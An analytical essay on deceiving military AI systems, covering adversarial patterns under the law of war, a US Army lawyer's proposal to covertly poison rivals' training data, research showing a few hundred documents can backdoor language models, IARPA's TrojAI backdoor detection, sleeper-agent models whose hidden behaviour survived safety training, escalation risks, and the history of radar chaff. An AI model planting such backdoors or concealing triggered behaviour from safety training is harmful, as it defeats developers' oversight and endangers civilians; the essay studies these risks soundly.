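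If the pattern instead makes the model label the tank as an ambulance, the tank still escapes, but under a label that the law protects. Kwik discusses a close parallel, in which a system mistakes soldiers for Red Cross staff, and asks who has been deceived. If a human operator sees "ambulance" on the screen and cancels the strike, there is a good argument that this is perfidy. If the weapon decides alone, Kwik leans towards the view that it is not, because the rule is about deceiving a human and a machine is only executing its program. The opposite view is that the machine is an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving the machine deceives the owner.

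Kwik suggests this only tentatively, and there is a practical argument for the opposite view. An army that loses soldiers to false ambulances will probably program its weapons to give less weight to the "ambulance" label, which will put real ambulances in greater danger whether or not a person was watching the screen. The law prohibits perfidy largely to prevent this loss of trust.

Intent also matters. An army that tests a pattern only on its own stand-in models may not know which label the enemy's model will produce. If that label is "ambulance", it is much harder to show that the army meant to abuse the law's protection than if it had designed the pattern to produce that label. Painting a red cross on the tank, by contrast, would clearly be a misuse of the emblem.

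A related trick makes a weapon detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on a roof, so that it calls off its strike to avoid excessive harm. Kwik is initially inclined to think this is not human shielding, because no real civilians are in danger, but concedes there are reasonable arguments on the other side.

In the last example, someone puts a pattern on a civilian bus that makes an enemy weapon classify the bus as a tank. If they do this to get the bus destroyed, perhaps to turn public opinion against the weapon's owner, they are attacking civilians and may be guilty of a war crime, even though the enemy fired the missile.

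The deceiver might instead want only to draw fire away from real tanks and not care what the weapon hits. Kwik cites a parallel from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Presumably the British wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy English homes. Kwik's test is whether harm was reasonably foreseeable. In the case of the bus it plainly was, because the deceiver chose a civilian vehicle and made it look like a target. The same pattern on a wooden frame in an empty field would be a lawful decoy.

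### Whether a deceiver can foresee the harm

The bus is an easy case because the deceiver chose what the weapon would hit. Often nobody can know what a deceived weapon will hit. A pattern that confuses a drone might send it into a field, a barn or a crowded street, and it seems harsh to hold the deceiver responsible for a path that only the drone's software determines.

William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, takes this position on what he calls a parry, which means turning violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. He argues that someone who parries has not taken over the weapon and so does not take on an attacker's duties. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, makes a similar distinction for hackers. A hacker who intends to make a weapon strike indiscriminately becomes responsible as the attacker. A hacker who only foresees that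 result may breach the duty of care, but the attacker's duties apparently stay with the weapon's owner.

Kwik accepts the objection where harm is unpredictable. Someone who corrupts a model that the enemy may use next month cannot weigh the danger to civilians before anyone has chosen the place or the battle, so covert poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. The harm from a backdoor is easier to predict, because whoever controls the trigger also controls when and where the weapon fails.

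Between these extremes, Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual and gives the deceiver an attacker's duties whenever the weapon will foreseeably become indiscriminate. The deceiver need not know which person or building it will hit. Making a weapon detect nonexistent tanks in a busy town will foreseeably send some of its shots into civilians, while doing so in an open field mostly will not. Kwik's main reason is that even a careful owner may be unable to detect a well-made pattern before the weapon fires. If the duties stayed with the owner, then no one able to protect the civilians would be required to do so.

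This is persuasive for decoys and false targets, where the deceiver at least chooses the place. It is less persuasive when the deceiver knows little about the enemy's system, as is normal in war. A deceiver who avoids finding out how the weapon behaves will foresee less and might claim lighter duties. The word "reasonably" limits that excuse, since a court could ask what a sensible commander would have expected. Courts would still have to work out what the deceiver knew. Kwik suggests inferring this from the design of the deception, but admits that the evidence will often be secret or gone, as a printed pattern is easy to remove. For that reason, Kwik addresses the framework mainly to soldiers who want to obey the law.

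### What the weapon's owner still owes

The owner of a deceived weapon cannot pass all responsibility to the deceiver. Even if the enemy breaks the law, the owner has to keep checking that the weapon is reliable and step in when it puts civilians at risk. According to Kwik, this duty covers only deceptions the owner can foresee and identify. Stripes on trucks now clearly meet that test, because photographs of them are public.

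A developer can make a detector less strict so that it finds trucks in unfamiliar paint, but it may then also classify civilian vehicles as military ones. RFE/RL notes that the roads on which Ukraine hunts trucks also carry civilian traffic. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told the broadcaster that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

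Suppose 100 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are military trucks. A strict detector flags nine of the trucks and 1% of the civilian vehicles, so about one alert in eleven is wrong. Then the army paints its trucks, and the detector finds only five. The detector's owner lowers the threshold until it finds nine again, but it now also flags 10% of the civilian vehicles, or nine of them, so half of the alerts are for civilian vehicles.

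The paint has not made any civilian vehicle look like a military one. The extra danger comes from the owner's decision to lower the threshold, so the owner must deal with it, and could do so by adding a thermal camera or giving operators more time to check each alert. Giving operators more time would slow the attacks, which would give the trucks some of the protection their drivers wanted.

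## Proposals to corrupt the data behind an adversary's AI

Paint and decoys deceive a model that has already been trained. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should act earlier, by covertly corrupting the data rivals use to train their military AI.

The post, written at the Army's law school, is one officer's opinion and not American policy. The idea was not new. Strom had reviewed research on data poisoning in 2021, and PLA authors list corrupted data among their own methods. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, also studied data poisoning, with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Conti adds a legal route for corrupting an adversary's data and admits several weaknesses in the plan.

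### The case for covert poisoning

Conti imagines enemy drones that classify military vehicles. If someone corrupts their training data, they may misidentify American vehicles in a war.

Conti claims that this would cost the United States little, while the victim would have to spend heavily to find and repair the damage. The effect could also last, since a backdoor could pass the enemy's tests and remain in the model until a war. An army that stopped trusting its targeting software might go back to slower human decisions.

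The legal basis is Title 50 of the United States Code, which deals with war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government acknowledging its role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding, and Congress must be notified. Conti argues that data poisoning fits this definition and can take place in peacetime, and that an intelligence agency could lead it with technical help from the Pentagon. The precedent is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which the military carried out under Title 50 authority.

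This is a plausible reading of American law, but Title 50 governs only who in Washington must approve an operation, and an approved operation could still be unlawful internationally. Conti also does not discuss a 2018 law in which Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which falls outside the definition of covert action. The Pentagon might therefore be able to poison data over a network without a presidential finding, which is one of the plan's safeguards.

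Conti also recommends following the principles of the law of war, though they do not bind peacetime intelligence work. Planners would leave civilian systems alone and design each trigger to work only in a clearly defined military situation.

The post warns that rivals can retaliate in kind, and that the United States is particularly exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. It also warns that if a weapon whose data was poisoned kills civilians, its owner may blame the United States, especially if investigators find traces of the interference. Conti expects some armies to keep using a system they know to be faulty, as long as it still destroys things.

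### Getting into the data

Getting access to the data is the weakest part of the plan. Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of success, but calls this the most difficult and riskiest method. An intelligence service would have to recruit the engineer, stay in contact for years and accept that the engineer might be imprisoned or killed.

Conti sees an opportunity in the movement of researchers between the United States and China, and cites Scharre's finding that over 90% of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. But this figure seems to weaken the argument, because people who stay do not work in Chinese military laboratories. Those who return would attract more suspicion if Washington adopted the plan. Some students might also decide not to come, which would deprive the United States of their talent.

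Insiders can do damage. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, mention an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Few details are public, but the case suggests that even a junior employee can interfere with training, and it shows that an employer can notice.

A recent experiment, *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), has a goal much like Conti's. The researchers trained a small neural network to classify vehicles by sound, and with clean data it was right 87.6% of the time. The attacker wants the network to mistake trucks for cars without lowering its overall accuracy enough for anyone to notice. This is realistic because a rare class has little effect on overall accuracy. If trucks make up 3% of the recordings, a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most three percentage points. But the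 researchers assume that the attacker can already change the training files, which would be the hard part for an intelligence service.

An outsider may be able to corrupt an army's data if the army collects it from places the outsider can reach, such as the battlefield or the public internet. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, including classified images of military equipment and the signatures of various radars. An army short of data may accept public or commercial material that it would otherwise reject, although it would presumably check pictures of American weapons more carefully than most.

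### How few documents it takes

The best evidence for Conti's claim of low cost concerns language models, which learn from huge amounts of public text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

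The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to plant a harmless backdoor, which would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. The rise exceeded 200 for every size of model when the attack used 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

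The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The new result suggests that an attacker would need roughly 600 times fewer documents for a model of that size.

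Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

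This is strong evidence about how many documents a backdoor needs, but weaker evidence that a military could use the method. Making a model produce gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can do. An army would soon notice if its model produced gibberish, and an attacker would rather the model overlook a brigade. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's leading models. Above all, they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full safety training that developers do before release, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

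Other studies, which Reese and colleagues summarise, used more ambitious backdoors.

| Effect of the poison | Data that the attacker corrupts | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, lasting through later training | Text for initial training | 0.001% |
| Altered beliefs or leaked prompts, lasting through later training | Text for initial training | 0.1% |
| Harmful behaviour | Examples of preferred answers | 0.5% |
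| Harmful answers to any request that includes a trigger | Human ratings of answers | about 5% |

In the table, subtle effects appear to require more poisoned data than crude ones. The first two rows are directly comparable, and changing a model's beliefs took a hundred times as much poisoned text as making it useless. The last two rows are percentages of much smaller datasets, so 5% of one may be fewer examples than 0.001% of the initial training text. But a company's own raters produce those smaller datasets, so an outsider cannot add to them by posting on the internet.

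### Finding and removing a backdoor

Conti's claim about lasting effects depends on how well the victim can find and remove the poison. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, worked on this problem in TrojAI, a programme it announced in 2019. It published the final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026.

TrojAI assumed that the defender had a finished model but could not inspect its training data, as is common for anyone who buys or downloads a model. In each round, evaluators prepared a set of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart without seeing the set in advance. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

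Two methods of detecting backdoors did well. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, so a good detector for image models often failed on language models.

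The teams also found what they call natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. This makes defense harder, because an alarm doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Suppose an army screens 1,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. Its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. That produces about 59 alarms, only nine of them real, and the army has to investigate or discard some 50 good models. This supports Conti's argument that poisoning burdens the victim more than the attacker, even if the attacker has poisoned very little.

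Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. They also describe research on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

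Souly and colleagues found, however, that further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to explain why. An attacker who plants a backdoor in peacetime therefore cannot know whether it will still work several years later.

If the poison is only in a model, it disappears when the army replaces that model with one trained from scratch on clean data. Armies that keep pace with civilian AI may do this every year or so. If the poison is in an archive of training images, each new model may learn it again until someone checks the archive. Conti would therefore do better to target the data than any particular model.

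America's rivals can also use TrojAI's methods, because IARPA published datasets and a public ranking of detectors. The program's researchers tried their detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, but they warn against taking comfort from this. A covert operation by a competent intelligence service would be the hardest kind of attack to find, and would more likely target a military model than one on a public website.

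### Aiming the poison and knowing whether it worked

Poisoned public text cannot be aimed at one country. American and Chinese companies collect much of the same internet text, and both militaries use commercial language models or models derived from them. A backdoor that the United States intended for a Chinese model could end up in software used by American staff officers. China could also discover the trigger and use it against them.

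A narrow trigger reduces this danger, as Conti suggests. There is some evidence that triggers can be made narrow, since the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rarely responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. But those triggers were phrases, which are either in a text or not, while a trigger for a drone has to work through dust, distance and changing light. Attempts to fool overhead cameras with printed patches show how much can go wrong in physical conditions like these.

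In the post, Conti withdraws the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and writes instead that it may "statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". The revised claim is more accurate, but a statistical effect is difficult to plan around.

The effect of poisoning is also difficult to observe. Suppose an enemy drone normally misidentifies 5% of vehicles, and poisoning raises this to 8%. An observer would need about 1,050 identifications from before the poisoning and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. The United States would not normally have access to any of them. It could learn more from an agent inside the programme, but this would risk exposing the agent.

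The uncertainties also multiply. Suppose an operation has a 40% chance of getting poison into the data, the poison has a 50% chance of surviving until the war, and the backdoor then has a 50% chance of working through real sensors. The chance that all three happen is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

Those odds are too poor for a commander to send a convoy past enemy drones. The figures are invented, and a well-placed agent would improve the odds, but the attacker would still have to guess at each figure. Poisoning might be worth trying in addition to camouflage and decoys, which Conti also has in mind, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

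The risks of failure make a one-in-ten chance of success less attractive. An enemy that finds the poisoned data learns that the United States has been inside its programme, which gives it a reason to retaliate. The attacker may also not know if the poisoning has made a weapon dangerous to civilians. Planners could test Conti's safeguard, a trigger that works only in the right military situation, on their own copy of a model but not on the enemy's.

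### Flooding public sources with false signals

An army can also mislead decision-support systems by adding false reports to the news, social media and commercial data they take in. Strictly speaking, this is not data poisoning, because the model and its training stay the same.

Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for this kind of software. One system would combine maps with locations from news reports, commercial vendors and government sources. At least one other would help commanders plan responses to major events. Several requests specified "deep web crawling" to gather the data.

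In *The Data Is the Target*, published by Lawfare in November 2026, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco note that Russia and Israel, like China, are adopting AI decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. They warn that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilians who use the data.

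They had warned of the danger in March in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article written with Cole McFaul, a colleague at CSET. As The Decoder summarises it, militaries may be tempted to flood social media with false signals or disrupt companies that sell satellite images to deceive an opponent's AI. The three researchers fear that this could cause unintended escalation.

False posts are an old form of propaganda, and many would fool a human analyst too. They become counter-AI when they exploit a mistake that only the software would make. For example, a program that counts reports may treat 50 nearly identical posts about a troop train as 50 witnesses, when a person reading them would probably suspect one author. An attacker can also produce more posts than any staff could read, so analysts have to rely on the program's count.

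The warning is a forecast, but a believable one, because armies already use civilian data to find targets. Sherman (2026) reported in June that US Central Command had learned that an adversary, likely Iran, was tracking American forces in the Middle East with commercial location data. Such data records the positions of individual phones, and companies often obtain it through advertising technology. The obvious defence is to keep soldiers' phones out of the data, and another is to fill the market with records of fake phones.

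### Civilians who use the same data

False phones would also mislead people who have no part in the war, such as those who use location data to plan bus routes or estimate how many people have fled a city. An attacker who alters or blocks a satellite company's pictures affects all its customers, who may include farmers, insurers, journalists and aid agencies as well as an enemy's intelligence service.

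During a war, false reports meant to mislead an enemy's targeting software could immediately hinder rescue work. Suppose a rescue service receives ten genuine reports of collapsed buildings an hour through social media and can check 15, so it reaches all ten. If an army adds 45 false reports an hour and the service cannot tell them from the real ones, it checks 15 of 55 and reaches fewer than three of the ten real buildings on average.

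The law offers these civilians only uncertain protection. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that data can be a lawful target, and gives a digital log of weapons as a clear example. A commercial database that an enemy uses to find and attack soldiers and their families is a harder case, because the database is civilian but its use may make it a military objective. On that view, much ordinary data could become a target once an army's AI uses it, and the data's owners might never know.

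Even then, an attacker would have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, if corrupting the data counts as an attack at all. That harm is hard to estimate when thousands of unknown customers use the same feed.

False posts and pictures also remain in archives after the operation ends, and developers later train models on them. Data meant to briefly mislead one headquarters could accidentally poison civilian models, including those of the country that planted it.

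### How interference can escalate a crisis

Deceiving an enemy may lead it to do something worse than it would have done with the truth. Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim consider this risk in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a CSET policy brief. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty in a crisis, but an AI system can fail in ways that neither its owner nor its attacker expects, which adds a new kind of uncertainty. Hoffman and Kim describe three ways this could lead to escalation.

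| Type of escalation | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Accidental | An operation against an enemy's AI sets off failures that the attacker did not foresee |
| Inadvertent | An insecure or badly trained system gives leaders false information, and they act on it |
| Deliberate | Leaders discover that someone has compromised their AI, fear that they are about to lose important forces, and decide to act first |

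In a hypothetical example, two rivals, North and South, have sent ships to a disputed island. North wants to resupply its garrison there without a fight. To draw South's attention elsewhere, it spreads false posts about troops at a distant port, creates false ship-tracking signals nearby and disrupts a company that sells satellite pictures of the area.

South's software estimates the chance that North will attack within two days. Before the deception, the estimate is 2%. The software has learned that each of the three signs is five times as likely before an attack as at other times. It treats the signs as independent, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 125. In fact all three signs come from a single deception, which North would be only slightly more likely to carry out if it were planning an attack, so a fair multiplier might be 1.5.

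| | South's software | With one common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of attack before the signs | 2 to 98 | 2 to 98 |
| Multiplier | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 1.5 |
| Odds afterwards | 250 to 98 | 3 to 98 |
| Chance of attack | 72% | 3% |

South's generals believe they would lose 100 aircraft in a surprise attack, and 40 if they struck first, whether or not North planned to attack. By this rough calculation, they should strike if the chance of an attack is above 40%. They would wait if the chance were 3% and bomb the port if it were 72%.

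North did not want a war and had no reason to expect one. It knew that South's software followed public sources, but not that the software would count one trick three times. Deceivers normally lack this kind of knowledge, which makes deceiving decision-support software more dangerous than deceiving a drone's camera. The drone will usually just miss a truck or hit the wrong object, while a headquarters may misjudge what the other country is about to do.

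Even if South discovered the deception in time, tensions might not ease. Its engineers would wonder what else North had corrupted, perhaps including missile-warning software. If South has nuclear weapons on trucks, its leaders may fear that North has blinded South so it can destroy those weapons. Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI could find their missiles, according to Stanciuc. China might therefore see a small act of interference as part of a larger plan.

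North would struggle to reassure South, because it would have to admit to a covert operation to explain that the signs were false, and South would have little reason to believe the explanation. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may need new ways to send credible signals to China if the PLA comes to rely on AI to interpret events. Filling public sources with false signals would make credible signaling harder, since real signals travel through the same sources.

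The leader of US special operations has warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026).

Conti, by contrast, expects an enemy that distrusts its AI to become hesitant and slow. That is possible, and in some crises it would be welcome. If South's leaders had distrusted their software from the start, they might have ignored the 72% and telephoned North. But distrust can also push leaders to assume the worst, particularly if they think they could lose their forces by waiting. Hoffman and Kim's brief rests on scenarios, not past crises, so there is little evidence about which reaction is more common. An attacker who relied on hesitation would be taking a large risk.

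The side that might be deceived can apply some of the remedies itself. Hoffman and Kim recommend using AI for narrow questions and leaving an adversary's intentions to human judgement. They also want senior leaders to take part in testing the systems, so that those leaders recognise a failure when it occurs. In the example, an officer who knew how the software combined its evidence could have asked whether the three signs came from one source.

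CSET also recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations that target AI systems. The full brief limits this to cases where the risk of escalation is significant, which would cover missile warning and advice to national leaders but probably not a drone that targets trucks. Such a promise is hard to verify, because a poisoned dataset looks much like a clean one and software may fail without any tampering. Conti's programme would make the promise even harder to believe, since its purpose is to interfere in peacetime without anyone knowing who did it.

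## Radar chaff in the Second World War: a countermeasure both sides held back

Britain and Germany once practised this kind of restraint without any agreement between them. By 1942 both knew that chaff, strips of foil or metallised paper dropped from aircraft, could fill a radar screen with false echoes. The British called it Window and the Germans called it Düppel. Neither side used it against the other until July 1943 because, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each feared that the enemy would copy it.

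Chaff fooled trained radar operators rather than machine-learning systems, but its wartime records are open. Historians can trace who wanted to hold it back, what harm the delay did, and how fast the enemy recovered. No comparable records are public for attacks on military AI.

### How a paper strip imitates a bomber

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the ones that bounce back. When the waves hit a metal strip, they drive electrons back and forth along it, and this movement sends out waves in turn. If the strip is about half a wavelength long, the electrons' natural frequency matches the radar's, and the echo is far stronger than expected for the strip's size. The Würzburg radars, which directed German guns, searchlights and night fighters, had a wavelength of 53.6 cm, according to *Düppel considerations*, a web page on the German side of the story. The best strip length against them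 was therefore about 27 cm.

Engineers measure the strength of an echo as an area, σ. For a half-wavelength strip tumbling at random, the usual approximation is

σ ≈ 0.15 × λ² = 0.15 × 0.536² ≈ 0.043 square metres

where λ is the wavelength in metres. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator in 1943, writes in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) that 2,000 strips looked like one heavy bomber. By the formula, their combined echo would be about 86 square metres, which is plausible for a large aircraft.

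Each bomber dropped one bundle a minute. Furner cites a calculation by Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, that a force of more than 700 bombers would have looked like 11,000. That is right only if each bundle produced an echo for about 15 minutes.

Chaff had a weakness from the start, which Churchill describes in *"The Hinge of Fate": "Window" Reduces Bomber Losses* (1950), an extract from his memoirs. The strips drift with the wind, while a bomber flies at hundreds of miles an hour, so an operator could in principle tell them apart, but would have only a few minutes to do it.

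### Fifteen months of argument

Churchill traces the idea of chaff to 1937, when the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted him to suggest it to an air defence committee. Nobody tested it until early 1942, when Joan Curran, a scientist at Britain's radar laboratory, worked out a practical way to use the strips and secret trials succeeded.

The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lindemann (by then Lord Cherwell), Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would affect night-fighter radars as well as gun-aiming radars. If German bombers used it too, British night fighters could lose them in the dark. The Chiefs withdrew their approval.

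By then the secret was leaking through airmen's gossip, and Window had even inspired a cartoon in the Daily Mirror. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942, British air intelligence reported that it was "certain" the Germans understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, who had guided Britain's early work on radar, thought this settled the matter in favour of using Window. Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, still worried about his night fighters, and a conference in November postponed the decision again. From then on, Britain held Window back mainly to avoid provoking the Germans into using what they already knew.

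Accounts differ on how strongly Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, supported Window, though his crews had the most to gain from it. Furner describes him as unwavering in wanting it, and Harris later wrote that by 1942 he was certain the time had come to use it. But Harris did not attend the November conference. His deputy, Robert Saundby, did not press for Window there and argued that flying the bombers close together was already disrupting the German defences.

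Mounting bomber losses strengthened the case for using Window. In March 1943 the Air Staff estimated that night fighters caused 70% of the losses to enemy action, and that half of those fighters depended on radar. Guns caused the other 30%, and radar-controlled guns accounted for two-thirds of that. The Air Staff concluded that Window might save 35% of the bombers that the Germans were shooting down. That figure matches the share lost to radar-dependent fighters alone (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), and adding the radar-controlled guns (0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2) would have made it 55%. Even 35% was optimistic, because it assumed that a fighter without working radar would never find a bomber.

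The threat of retaliation was also shrinking. The Air Ministry had estimated that Germany could send 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England in a maximum effort, but it halved that estimate in June 1943.

A conference in April agreed to start using Window on 1 May, although the factories were making too few strips and cutting them to the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then delayed its use again so that the Germans could not copy it in time to disrupt the invasion of Sicily.

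Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), calculated that using Window since April might have saved 230 British bombers, while German imitation might have saved 16 German ones. By 15 July the Chiefs put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. At seven men to a heavy bomber, that is about 2,000 airmen. These estimates assume that Window would have stayed fully effective for three and a half months, which later events make doubtful.

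Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still objected. Portal's comparison of aircraft did not answer Morrison's concern, which was what German bombers might do to British cities if the defences failed. Portal replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision, and Bomber Command received permission to begin on 23 July. (His memoirs place the deciding conference on 22 June, but the records show that the final decision came on 15 July.)

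### Losses over Hamburg and afterwards

Bomber Command first used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, against Hamburg. Searchlights swung aimlessly, and British listeners heard German ground controllers and pilots arguing over the radio.

| Attack on Hamburg | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 27 | 3.5% |
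| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

Furner gives 27 losses for the third attack, the only figure that fits the recorded total of 86. Some accounts give 30. The last attack took place in violent thunderstorms, so its losses are hard to compare with those of the other attacks.

In the six heavy attacks on Hamburg before Window, the loss rate had been 6.1%. The Air Ministry estimated that Window saved 78 bombers on the first night, but this can't be right, because a force of 791 would have lost only about 48 at the old rate. The saving was about 36.

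Chaff reduced bomber losses, which allowed Bomber Command to keep returning to Hamburg and made its attacks more destructive. The bombing killed roughly 40,000 people.

The benefit soon faded, as the figures for major night attacks on Germany show.

| Period in 1943 | Sorties | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Four attacks on Hamburg | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
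| Other attacks, late July to mid-November | 13,926 | 609 | 4.4% |

Churchill's claim that losses "dropped to nearly half" for some months is roughly true of Hamburg but not of the months that followed. He also claims that losses never returned to their earlier level, but Furner reports about 600 aircraft lost in some 10,000 sorties (about 6%) during the Battle of Berlin, from November 1943 to March 1944.

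These figures probably understate Window's effect. After Hamburg the bombers flew deeper into Germany, and the German night-fighter force was growing, so losses might well have risen without Window. The share of bombers that returned damaged fell from 11.5% in the Battle of the Ruhr to 6.6% afterwards. Most of that damage came from guns, which needed radar to aim at night, so Window may have contributed to the fall, but the Ruhr also had more guns than most other targets. Price, writing about an earlier British jamming campaign, warns that this kind of analysis means "trying to deduce reasons why things did not happen".

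### How quickly the Germans adapted

German operators found a way around Window within days, mostly by relying less on radar. On 25 July, during an attack on Essen, they realised what the British were doing. Two nights later, ground controllers were broadcasting a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream and leaving pilots to find their own targets, rather than guiding each fighter to a particular bomber. By 29 July the fighters were making nearly 100 interceptions in a night.

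Other pilots waited over the target and looked for bombers against the light of the fires, a method known as Wild Boar. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* includes an interview with a German radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin in August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night". It also reports that the RAF lost 47 of the 622 aircraft it sent to Berlin on 31 August, or 7.6%, and 6.3% three nights later, less than six weeks after the first use of Window.

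The engineers took longer. Their main idea was to use the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something that is moving towards or away from the radar. The change is

f = 2v / λ

where v is the object's speed along the line to the radar. For a bomber approaching at 100 metres per second, the Würzburg's echo shifts by 2 × 100 / 0.536, or about 373 hertz. A strip drifting at 10 metres per second shifts it by only 37. A device that measures the shift can therefore separate the two, unless the bomber is flying across the beam, when its shift falls to nearly zero.

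German engineers demonstrated such a device, the Würzlaus, on 10 August, 17 days after the first attack. A month later they showed an improved version and a second device, Nürnberg, which helped operators recognise the flutter that propellers add to an echo. But equipping every radar in Germany was a much larger task. The table of contents of Price (1985), *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, still lists the Würzlaus among German reactions in a later phase of the war, when American bombers were also dropping chaff.

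### What secrecy did to the defences

The Germans had good reason to prepare sooner. But according to Churchill, when a German technician proposed using chaff, Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, had all the papers impounded and forbade anyone to mention it. This order may have stopped Germany from protecting its own radars.

A wartime timetable summarised in *Düppel considerations* shows that German work on countermeasures did continue. Scientists discussed the threat at a conference in January 1942. That October the air ministry called for immediate action, and in December it told the head of radio research to develop countermeasures. In January 1943 a test station proposed investigating the Doppler method. But the first demonstration in the timetable came after Hamburg, eight months after the December order. Secrecy probably slowed the work, and it made operators hard to train because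 they could not practise against something nobody was allowed to mention. The lack of an urgent threat may have mattered as much.

Britain used the delay better. Fighter Command had wanted to keep Window secret until it had a defence against it, and Furner writes that the command remained unhappy until it saw evidence that a new night-fighter radar could pick out aircraft among the strips. Churchill writes that protecting British radars received the highest priority once he and the service chiefs had decided to use Window.

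German bombers first dropped Düppel on England in October 1943, about 11 weeks after the Hamburg raid. The strips were 80 cm long, which suited older British radars with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. Newer British night fighters had 10 cm radars, which required 5 cm strips. Düppel helped the Luftwaffe in a raid on the Italian port of Bari that December, but it achieved little against England. The retaliation Britain had feared for more than a year was therefore mild. It might have been worse in 1942, when Germany had more bombers. Churchill thought on the whole that Britain had released Window "at about the right time".

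### How far the comparison with AI goes

Britain and Germany both held back chaff because each feared the other would copy it, and neither could yet protect its own radar against it. Once Germany had few bombers left and Britain had a better night-fighter radar, Britain had little reason to wait. Restraint over attacks on military AI would probably be just as fragile, because a country that relies less on AI than its rival, or has protected its own systems better, has less to fear if the rival copies its attacks.

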